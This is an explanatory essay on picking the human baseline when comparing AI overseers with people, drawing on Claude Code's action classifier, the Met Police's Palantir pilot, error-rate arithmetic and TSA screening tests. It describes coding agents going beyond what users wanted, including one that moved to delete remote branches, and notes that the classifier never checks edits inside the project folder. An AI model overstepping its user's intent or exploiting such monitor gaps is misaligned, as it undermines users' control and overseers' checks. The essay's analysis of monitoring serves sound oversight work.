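# Choosing the human baseline for judging AI oversight

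## What an overseer does and what a baseline is for

Oversight means watching what others do, with the power to flag, block or report it. Overseers include a guard watching camera screens, a police inspector who checks on constables, and a programmer who has to approve each command before software runs it. Companies and public bodies now propose AI systems for jobs like these, usually arguing that the AI does the job better than people do. The human baseline is the human performance that the AI is compared against.

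One such proposal concerns Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes and runs code for a user. By default, the tool used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic launched an alternative, announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), that hands these decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that sorts its inputs into categories (here "allow" and "block"). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". The classifier has been the default on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions since August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps.

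On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. Whether that is good enough depends, as Anthropic concedes, on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement for a user who has switched off approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for one who reads every command carefully. By August Anthropic was comparing it with a third baseline, "an average user clicking through prompts", and was still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A claim that the classifier is better than people has to specify which people, and the right baseline is itself disputed. It also has to specify the measure, because the 17% covers only harmful actions that got past, not how many harmless actions the classifier blocked or whether anyone could work out afterwards why it decided as it did.

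In Claude Code an AI system watches another AI system, but AI systems are also used to watch people. London's Metropolitan Police has been piloting software with the data-analysis company Palantir that combines data the force already holds on its officers and picks out warning signs, such as persistent absence, unusual overtime or repeated misuse of police systems. The force says the software supports professional judgement and does not replace it. Jaffer reported in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (2026) that the pilot was still running on 2 December 2026, when the head of Palantir's UK arm spoke about it to a London Assembly committee.

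Both systems take over or assist work that a person used to do, either a user pressing "approve" or an investigator of police standards, so both need a human baseline. But mistakes can be more serious in policing, so an error rate that is tolerable for the coding classifier could be unacceptable for the police software. When the classifier wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually finds another route, which Anthropic says takes a single retry. If the software wrongly flags a police officer, the officer may face an investigation.

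### The four steps of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight of an AI system as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in the use of that system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Most of the definition also applies if the overseer is a machine or the overseen are people. By "deliberate", Gaube and colleagues mean that an organisation must assign the job to someone and train them for it. When the overseer is software, that responsibility stays with whoever installed it.

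Their framework describes a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, with a written rationale as part of the decision. For comparing overseers, it helps to divide the work slightly differently into selecting what to look at, judging it, acting on the judgment and recording it. A test that scores an overseer's answers on a set of supplied cases covers only the judging.

An overseer can miss a harmful action because it never selects that action for review. Claude Code's classifier never sees file searches or edits inside the user's project folder. Anthropic's reasons are that searches change nothing and users can review edits later, but a harmful edit there would go through without the classifier checking it. People also choose what to check, and not always by risk. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people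 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches were to check borderline marks, to look where the AI seemed weak, or to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A workshop of twelve people can't establish how common these habits are, but the last one would leave errors in the answers that are tedious to read.

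According to Gaube and colleagues, judging can go wrong in at least three ways: the relevant cue never reaches the overseer, the overseer doesn't notice it, or the overseer notices it but misreads it. In an incident that Anthropic recounts, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent moved to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. A person asked to approve that command might not be able to tell from the prompt that the branches are remote. If the prompt does make this clear, the person might skim past it, or might see it and assume that the user wanted the remote branches deleted. Clearer prompts would help with the first of these mistakes but do little for the last.

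A sound judgment doesn't help if the overseer can't or won't act on it. Some overseers lack the authority to stop what they see. Others work under productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the things that undermine oversight. An overseer may also be too late to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if an action becomes irreversible once software goes live, a checkpoint after that moment can only document the result. Overseers can also err by stopping harmless work.

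Recording is the last step and the easiest to skip, because the day's work gets done without it. The record may be missing, or it may give the outcome without the reasons. A recorded click on "approve", for example, doesn't show whether the person had read the command, so a later reader can't use it to find out which of the other steps failed.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harm

Two numbers describe how well an overseer detects harm. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the overseer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Statisticians and Anthropic call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. People tend to misjudge them because each rate has its own denominator.

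Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 16 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the 9,980 harmless actions, which makes about 100 false alarms. Of roughly 116 flags, 16 are right, or about 14%. An overseer with a 1% false alarm rate is therefore wrong about six times out of seven when it raises the alarm. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

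$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

When harm is rare, *p* is tiny and the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Changing one number at a time makes this visible:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1% | 16 | about 100 | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
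| 20 | 20% | 0.1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 1% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes a flag much more trustworthy, while halving the miss rate makes little difference. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches for computer break-ins.

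The bottom row of the table shows the same overseer as the top row, tested on a set in which half the cases are harmful. The proportion of harmful cases in test sets is often closer to that than to the proportion in a working day. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does not report F1, a common score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, because F1 changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the set. It instead reports the catch rate at a false alarm rate below 10%. This is a sounder way to compare monitors, but in the example above a 10% false alarm rate would mean nearly 1,000 false alarms in the search for 20 harmful actions.

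An overseer can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence it takes to raise a flag. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, gave an example on behalf of a US National Academies committee that he chaired. An agency gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail it, nearly all of them innocent. If it is strict enough that only about 40 innocent people fail, it misses eight of the spies. The test is equally good at telling spies from innocent employees at both settings. Which setting is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), describes the drawbacks of the sensitive setting, which leads to either stalled careers for loyal staff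 or expensive investigations to find the few real threats in a large pool.

A miss rate alone is close to useless as evidence that a machine beats people, because an overseer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. A fair comparison gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for both the machine and the people, on the same cases.

The two rates are harder to measure in real work than to define. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms and review a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. In the worked example, estimating false alarms means reading 116 cases, which would take a few days at most. Estimating misses means looking for four harmful actions among 9,884 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 would contain none of the four about 80% of the time, so an organisation that has found no misses may have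 reviewed too few cases.

### Deviation, discretion, misconduct and trace

Neither rate describes how overseers behave, and doing so requires a few more terms. A deviation is a departure from the rules of the job. For example, under the Department for Transport's *Statutory guidance for local authorities in England on civil enforcement*, a parking officer must not ticket a car that has overstayed its permitted time in a parking place by ten minutes or less. An officer who misreads the clock and tickets a car that has overstayed by eight minutes has committed a deviation. Deviations can come from error, judgment or abuse.

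Discretion is a person's freedom to choose between permitted actions. A council may let its officers give a spoken warning instead of a ticket when the contravention is minor and the driver is present, so an officer who chooses the warning breaks no rule. Misconduct is a deviation that the overseer knows, or should know, is forbidden, such as letting a friend off or taking twenty pounds to ignore a contravention.

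To someone across the street, the warning and the bribe look much alike, because both involve a conversation and leave the car without a ticket. A trace, which is a record from which someone else can later establish who did what and on what grounds, could distinguish them. The Department for Transport recommends a good trace for tickets, with photographs, the officer's notes and identification number, and the times at which observation began and ended. But the driver who paid the twenty pounds never got a ticket, so the bribe left no such record. Acts of misconduct differ in their capture probability, the chance that they end up in a record that someone recognises as misconduct, and this one's is low. The department's remedy is to leave most discretion to the back-office staff who handle drivers' challenges, partly to protect officers on the street from suspicion of favouritism or bribery.

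An overseer who is good at detecting problems can still abuse the position. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, Faas and colleagues list four things an effective overseer must have: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (they are not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. A detection test mostly measures knowledge. Someone with plenty of knowledge and power can use both for private ends, as when a detective who is quick at finding people in a police database uses it to find an ex-partner.

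Police forces do have to deal with this. During its Palantir pilot, the Metropolitan Police was pursuing suspicions of abuse of authority for sexual purposes and misuse of the force's computer systems, and it was assessing 98 officers over abuse of its shift-scheduling software. These suspicions were at various stages of inquiry, but an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Metropolitan Police Use Palantir AI to Uncover Officer Misconduct* (2026), describes the exercise as "uncovering widespread misconduct" among hundreds of officers. That description treats the software's flags as confirmed misconduct. When harm is rare, a large share of flags can be false, which is a reason to wait until someone has reviewed them.

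An overseer's accuracy, conduct and traceability need separate measurements. The miss rate and the false alarm rate measure accuracy. Conduct is measured by how often the overseer departs from the rules, and how often it does so knowingly. Test cases won't reveal this if the overseer behaves well in tests. To measure traceability, an evaluator can give an outsider a sample of past decisions and count how many the outsider can reconstruct, including the grounds for them. An AI overseer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A classifier takes no bribes, but if its log holds only the word "blocked" and a time, an outsider will learn less from it than from a parking officer's photographs and notes.

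## Which people the machine should be compared with

Suppose a police force logs every search that its staff make in a confidential database, about 100,000 a year. Its rules allow searches only for police work, but 200 of these are personal, such as looking up an ex-partner, a neighbour or a daughter's new boyfriend. The force is considering software that reads the log and flags suspicious searches. The software has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so in a year it would catch 140 of the 200 improper searches and wrongly flag about 1,000 proper ones. Whether it would do better than people depends on which people it is compared with. There are at least six possible baselines, including having no one check the log.

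If nobody reads the log at present, the alternative to the software is no oversight at all, which catches nothing and accuses no one. The force can use this comparison to decide whether the software is worth switching on. The software would raise about seven false alarms for every abuse it catches, so, running costs aside, it is worth using if a false alarm does less than about a seventh of the harm of an undetected abuse.

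More likely, sergeants already skim the log, spending perhaps 20 seconds on each search. Their results are the typical-practice baseline, which includes the work of sergeants who are half asleep and of those who see a friend's name and scroll on. By comparing the software with this baseline, the force can learn whether it would improve on this year's results.

A trained investigator with ten minutes for each search, and no friends in the force, would do much better than the sergeants. This careful-expert baseline shows how much of the abuse a person could detect from the log. Reviewing every search this way would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

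The force's manual describes an even better supervisor, who checks every search and reports all the improper ones. The force needs the manual to define what counts as a deviation, but every real overseer, human or machine, falls short of the one it describes.

The force could also improve its current human oversight. It might hide the searcher's name from the reviewer, allow a full minute for each search, and slip known improper searches into the log to test whether the reviewer catches them. Spending a minute on each search would take about one full-time job. The force can compare the software with human reviewers working under the reforms it can afford, to see whether the software is a better use of money than fixing the present arrangement.

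The sixth option is people and machine together. An investigator could spend ten minutes on each of the software's 1,140 flags, which would take only 190 hours a year. The force would then ask whether the investigator improves on the software's results, which depends on how often the investigator disagrees with the software when it is wrong.

With invented figures for each alternative, the verdict on the same software changes from row to row:

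| Alternative | Caught, of 200 | False alarms | Verdict on the software alone (140 caught, about 1,000 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | Better, if false alarms do little harm |
| Typical practice | 60 | 1,000 | Better |
| Careful expert | 180 | 200 | Worse |
| Overseer the rules describe | 200 | 0 | Worse |
| Human overseers after reform | 150 | 800 | Slightly worse |
| People and machine together | 126 | 100 | A few more catches, far more false alarms |

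The figures for reform and for the pairing would be the hardest to get in real life, because the force could only get them by trying both.

### The argument for typical practice

The argument for comparing a machine with typical practice has four steps:

1. An organisation deciding how to do a job can choose only among options that are really available.
2. The available human option is the people who do the job now, and they are flawed.
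3. So a flaw in the machine isn't enough to show that the machine is the wrong choice.
4. The machine is the better choice if its flaws do less harm than theirs.

The insistence on available options has a well-known source in economics. In 1969 Harold Demsetz complained that economists compared real institutions with an ideal and declared them inefficient when they fell short. He called this the nirvana approach. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage, in which Demsetz recommends comparing "alternative real institutional arrangements" with one another. An ideal can still be used to measure how far each arrangement falls short, and this is the proper use of the police manual.

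Demsetz thought the nirvana approach led people into three fallacies. They assume an untried arrangement would be better ("the grass is always greener"), forget that the alternative has drawbacks too (the "free lunch"), or blame an arrangement for failings that would disappear only if people were different. Someone who rejects the software because a perfectly diligent supervisor would have caught the other 60 searches commits the third fallacy.

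Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, make a similar argument about AI in government. They describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, one prone to fatigue, limited memory, prejudice and groupthink, so officials are choosing between two imperfect algorithms. A companion paper, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), gives examples of flawed human decisions. US officials who process disability claims reach markedly different results from one another, and judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. More recently, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting which defendants will misbehave if released before trial (Courthouse News, *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*).

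Coglianese and Lai would automate a task only if the agency has enough money and expertise, can state its goal precisely, has plenty of relevant data, and can expect the data to resemble the cases the system will handle. For instance, software trained on patrol officers' searches might fail on a fraud unit's, because the unit looks up many people who aren't suspected of anything. Once a task meets these conditions, the system has to be "just better than the status quo".

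That standard is lower than the argument supports. If a choice should be among available options, the machine has to beat the best of them, and the status quo is only one. Coglianese and Lai say little about improving human performance, except that training and overseeing people "can be costly or ineffective (or both)". Training and oversight may also be inexpensive and effective. Governments sometimes choose more people over more software. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of Coglianese and Lai's argument in The Regulatory Review, reports that in early 2022 the US Internal Revenue Service had a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns and was trying to clear it by hiring up to 10,000 employees. A fair assessment of software for that job would have compared it with hiring those employees, including the cost of their salaries, as well as with leaving the backlog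 as it was.

The machine in the comparison has to be real too. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut jailing before trial by up to 42% with no change in crime, and could increase the number of water polluters that inspectors identify by as much as 600%. Both figures compare an algorithm's projected results with the actual results of judges and inspectors. In practice, judges might overrule the algorithm, and polluters might learn what attracts an inspection. Comparing a projected machine with actual people is the nirvana approach again, with the machine as the ideal. This is an easy mistake to make; Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds a perfect example of the nirvana approach in Demsetz's own earlier article on property rights. Coglianese and Lai rightly tell agencies to validate a system before relying on it.

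The argument refutes the view that a machine should be rejected merely because it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that typical practice is the only human performance worth measuring.

### The argument that people and machines differ in kind

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that because humans decide badly, machines will decide better. In their view, the argument treats machine decisions as human decisions without the bias and inconsistency, when the two are different in kind. They are writing about decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, which covers the police software but mostly not a classifier that watches a coding agent.

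They first argue that automation changes what a decision is based on as well as who makes it, because it favours whatever someone can quantify. A university that automates admissions will tend to rely on grades and test scores, and an applicant's unusual experience will count for less, though nobody has decided that it should.

They also argue that many decisions about people have no correct answer to score anyone against. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed the crime, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, and a more accurate forecast of reoffending doesn't settle that. The forecast is also hard to check, because the sentence affects whether the person reoffends.

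Scale is another worry, because a biased official affects a limited number of cases, often inconsistently, while a biased algorithm repeats the same bias in every case it handles. Finally, Solove and Matsumi think that when people decide badly, the goals and structure of the decision are often at fault. Using a machine leaves these unchanged and draws attention away from them. On this view, poor human practice is a reason to reform the practice but not yet to automate it.

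Human and software overseers can be compared by their results even though they differ in kind. An officer's search for an ex-partner's address breaks the rules whoever reviews it, so the police force can count how many such searches each overseer catches. The objection that they differ in kind is stronger after detection, when someone must decide whether the officer deserves a quiet word, a formal warning or dismissal. That decision has no miss rate, so a good score at flagging searches supports letting software flag them, but not letting it choose the punishment.

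Part of Solove and Matsumi's case is also out of date, because their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. A language model isn't limited to quantities and can read the explanation an officer typed beside a search. It is still unclear whether it weighs the explanation as a fair-minded person would, but evaluators can test that with cases on which fair-minded people agree.

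The point about scale matters more for overseers than for most decision-makers, because the people they watch adapt. Suppose the software passes any search that has a real case number typed beside it. Officers who discover this will start typing case numbers, and the miss rate will climb well above 30%. Sergeants have blind spots too, but each has different ones. However, once the force finds the software's fault, it can correct it everywhere at once, and Coglianese and Lai argue that this may be easier than retraining many people. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who says one should ask whether a machine's flaws are easier to find and remedy than a person's. A single miss rate, measured before anyone has had time to adapt, doesn't show whether they are.

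Solove and Matsumi are right that reform belongs among the options, but it has to be as real an option as the machine. Their essay notes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges who see a COMPAS score to also see a list of the tool's limitations. Such warnings cost very little, but when researchers gave the same ones to participants in an experiment, the warnings had "no significant effect" on their decisions. Hiding names from the reviewer seems more promising, since it removes the chance to favour a friend instead of asking the reviewer to resist it. Still, anyone who proposes this owes the force a price and trial results, just as a software vendor does. If the force doesn't intend to pay for a reform, it can't use that reform as grounds for turning the software down.

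Solove and Matsumi also doubt the "Better Together Argument", the hope that a person and a machine will outdo a person alone. People who review automated output readily defer to it, and when they depart from it they often make the result less accurate. The pair's error rates therefore need to be measured directly, because nobody can work them out by combining the machine's best qualities with the person's.

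### Whether a machine owes a fuller explanation than a person

The comparison so far has applied the same measures to people and machines, but philosophers disagree about whether it should do so for transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue against a double standard. They point out that a judge explaining a sentence cites considerations such as the gravity of the offence, which justify the decision without revealing the mental process behind it. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, even though nobody can inspect how the judge arrived at it.

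People who demand that software expose its inner workings are therefore asking for something that no person supplies. Zerilli and colleagues would accept from a machine the sort of explanation that people give, such as which factors counted and how heavily. They would also accept a statement of what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer's system might tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. They argue that the amount of explanation required should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. The one exception they allow is that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

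Psychological research gives some support to their suspicion that people overestimate how transparent humans are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Defenders of a stricter standard reply that reasons aren't always enough. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Saying that the system "believed" this, as one might explain a person's action, wouldn't help an engineer much, because the engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Designers can inspect and change software in ways that nobody can inspect or change a brain, which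 gives them more responsibility for it and a reason to expect more of it. Defenders add that some neural networks combine their inputs in ways that match no reason a person would recognise, so a tool that supplies a readable reason for such a network's output may not describe the actual calculation.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, and still wants more transparency from it. Human minds are opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar across people, and we have long experience with them. AI systems differ in their data and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes could produce results that nobody has learned to expect. Hill thinks this removes the double standard, because people and AI are both judged on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and AI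 does worse.

This argument is persuasive about accidents, because a chief inspector has seen many sergeants go wrong but has never seen this year's version of the software go wrong. It is less persuasive about misconduct, because a sergeant who passes a friend's improper search will write "no concerns" in the log, and that kind of opacity isn't safe even if it is familiar.

Much of the disagreement goes away if choosing an overseer is treated separately from running it. When the force is choosing, it should apply the same standard to software and sergeants. It would be odd to reject software because it can't reveal its inner workings while keeping sergeants who can't reveal theirs. Once the software is running, the force can reasonably ask more of it than of a sergeant wherever doing so takes little effort. For example, it can have the same version review the same search again with a different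 officer's name attached, and see whether the name changed the result. This test wouldn't work on a sergeant, who would remember the first review. Zerilli and colleagues also want more transparent algorithms, and nothing in their argument rules out a check like this one.

### Picking the baseline to suit the conclusion

According to the table, the software catches more than twice as many improper searches as the sergeants do, but it misses three times as many as a trained investigator does and wrongly flags five times as many proper searches. The vendor and a critic can therefore make opposite cases with accurate figures, depending on whether they compare the software with the sergeants or the investigator.

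A vendor or a critic can bias the comparison without changing the name of the baseline. "Human reviewers" might have 20 seconds or ten minutes for each review. A vendor can take the figures from the worst police station, or count the sergeants' favours to friends but leave out the days when the software was down. A critic can use the best station and leave out the favours because they're "not typical". Either side can report only the error rate that suits it.

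People sometimes use a baseline without noticing. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a mild form of aversion in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, with no clear evidence about which performs better. These people may well be comparing a real machine with an imagined human. An enthusiast who points to real officials' failings and assumes that software won't share them makes the opposite mistake.

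In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai recommend that officials judge the human and the digital option against the same checklist. They prefer this to a formal cost-benefit analysis or to the balancing test that US courts use for due process. A checklist is practical, but if officials write it after seeing the results, they can choose criteria that favour the option they already prefer.

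The police force can avoid this by writing down its terms before anyone runs a test. The terms would name the human alternatives, the time they get for each search, and whether lapses and favours count. They would also set a budget and a limit on how many extra false alarms the force will accept for each extra abuse caught. Suppose the budget is one full-time job and the limit is five. The budget rules out the investigator who reads everything. The software alone easily beats the sergeants, but it loses to the software and an investigator together. It catches only 14 more abuses than the pairing and raises 900 more false alarms, or about 64 for each extra catch. The reformed sergeants also lose to the pairing, at about 29 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

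Once these terms are written down, a vendor whose software loses to the pairing can't switch to the comparison with the sergeants, and a critic can't demand a comparison with the ten-minute investigator after the software has won. The force could still choose a weak alternative at the outset, but others can object before anyone knows whom the choice will favour. It also helps to publish more than one comparison, as Anthropic did for its coding classifier.

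## Measuring how well human overseers do their jobs

The police force's comparison used invented figures for its sergeants and its investigator. A real force would have to measure these figures. It could examine the outcomes of past reviews, plant known abuses in the log, watch reviewers at work, or give the same searches to a second reviewer. The first three methods usually make reviewers look better than they are, while the last can make them look worse.

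### Existing records

An organisation's own records are the cheapest source, since they already contain past decisions and their outcomes. Their main weakness is the selective labels problem, which means that outcomes are known only for cases that somebody acted on. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer and the AI disagreed, he could look up whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused applicant had no loan to repay.

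For the police log, the known outcomes are those of the searches that sergeants flagged. Suppose investigators follow up all 1,060 of the sergeants' flags and nothing else. They find 60 abuses. Nobody learns of the other 140, so according to the records the sergeants caught everything. The force then runs the software on the same log, and it flags 1,140 searches. The sergeants had flagged 240 of these too, including 45 of the 60 known abuses. The other 900 include 95 further abuses, but nobody has investigated them. An analyst who counts every uninvestigated search as proper gets the wrong answer:

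| Overseer | Caught, according to the records | False alarms, according to the records | Really caught | Real false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeants | 60 of 60 | 1,000 | 60 of 200 | 1,000 |
| Software | 45 of 60 | 1,095 | 140 of 200 | 1,000 |

The software is the better overseer, although it looks worse on both measures. A more careful analyst would say only that it caught between 45 and 945. The force can find the actual number by investigating the 900 extra flags, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes each.

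Bail decisions are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The bail research behind Coglianese and Lai's 42% figure relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it has jailed as many as a strict judge would. If the remaining defendants committed fewer crimes than those the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better. This method can't assess decisions about defendants whom even lenient judges jail. It also scores judges on one outcome, when they may care more about violent crime than about other offences, or may also want to treat racial groups fairly.

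A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when people make decisions with an AI's help in one group of cases and without it in another. For the police force, the reasoning would go as follows. The force divides the log at random between sergeants who see the software's flags and sergeants who don't, so that each half contains about the same number of abuses, *N*. Unaided sergeants catch 30 and aided sergeants catch 50. The difference in abuses missed is

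$$(N - 30) - (N - 50) = 20$$

The aided sergeants miss 20 fewer abuses, whatever *N* is. But with only 200 abuses a year, the two halves could easily differ by a dozen through luck, so the force would need a longer trial. Because *N* is unknown, the trial also can't show either group's miss rate. And it can only set limits on how the software would do alone, since the software might flag searches that no sergeant in the trial flagged.

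### Planted tests

In a planted test, the tester knows in advance which cases are harmful. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at most American airports, tests its screeners.

One method is threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag for the screener to spot. Each screener gets a monthly detection rate, and anyone who falls below a target has to take more training. The method tests only how well people read X-ray images, so a screener with a good score might still be careless when searching a bag by hand. The score also depends on how hard the pictures are. TSA may replace a picture that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it may reconsider a picture that many people miss in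 case it is unrealistically difficult. The detection rate could therefore stay steady because TSA keeps adjusting the pictures to suit its screeners.

The results were also incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported none. TSA explained that the projection software had been incompatible with some new X-ray machines, and that some older machines couldn't upload results automatically and staff hadn't sent them by hand.

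The other method is the covert test, in which an undercover tester tries to carry a weapon or a fake bomb through security. This tests the whole job, including the pat-down. In 2015, ABC News reported a leaked result showing that testers from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had got past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but screeners patted him down without finding the fake explosive taped to his back.

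The screeners were not solely to blame for the 96% miss rate. In testimony to Congress in November 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed the failures to technology and TSA procedures as well as human error (DHS OIG, 2015). The tests covered eight airports, and the testers were auditors with no special training. An AI that read X-ray images perfectly might still fail many such tests if it had to work with the same equipment and procedures. A vendor that compared its AI's miss rate on images with the 96% would be comparing one part of a checkpoint with the whole checkpoint.

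Covert tests stop working when the people being tested recognise them. In 2015 TSA had a contractor run its covert tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had previously run them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. Some airports borrowed people from other government agencies, but Zenko points out in *How Not to Red Team* that even a stranger may look or behave more like a government employee than a traveller.

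GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a later report, found the same problem when it compared tests by TSA headquarters with tests by airport staff, using about 15,600 tests from 2017 and 2018 with the same scenarios. At checkpoints, airport staff recorded higher detection rates than headquarters did, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit. Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO's investigators watched, but failed many headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because officials kept using the same bag.

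TSA's inspection office takes more precautions. Its teams warn the airport's security director only just before they start, test several checkpoints at the same time, and leave after one round because word spreads. They also discard results from screeners who have already faced the same item, following rules they set before the test begins.

Even a well-hidden test reveals little about why someone failed. TSA asks its testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not treating a procedure as important enough. The headquarters testers GAO watched said they chose one of these by default after ruling out the other two. This makes it hard to distinguish error from misconduct. A screener who never learned a step needs training, but one who knows the step and doesn't bother to follow it is a different problem.

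The government classifies the detection rates, so the public can't use most of this data to set a human baseline. The figures have been unreliable even inside the government. TSA was reporting the airport-run results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of its performance.

### Why people miss rare targets

A planted test can overstate how well people perform, even if nobody recognises it, because people find targets more easily when targets are common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first drew wide attention to this effect. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

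People might miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling a target from everything else, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets apart, but it made them demand more evidence, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large shift. This is the trade-off in Fienberg's lie-detector example. As targets become rare, people move towards the strict setting, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. Experience seems to offer little protection, since the shift was not reliably different for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

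The average shift is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favour striking results. Telling people after every case whether they were right also made the shift larger, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and most real overseers don't get such feedback. But the rare targets in these experiments mostly appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, and harm is much rarer than that in many real jobs. The shift grew as the gap between the common and rare target rates widened, so the effect at work could still be large.

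This can reverse a comparison with an AI. A classifier that judges each case separately against a fixed threshold might miss 15% of harmful cases however rare they are. Compared with people who had the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, it would miss about twice as many harmful cases in a test where half the cases are harmful, but half as many in a job where 1% are. To find out which overseer is better at the job, evaluators should test people with harmful cases as rare as they are at work. That takes a lot of reviewing, because when 1% of cases are harmful, a reviewer has to go through 5,000 cases to see 50 harmful ones.

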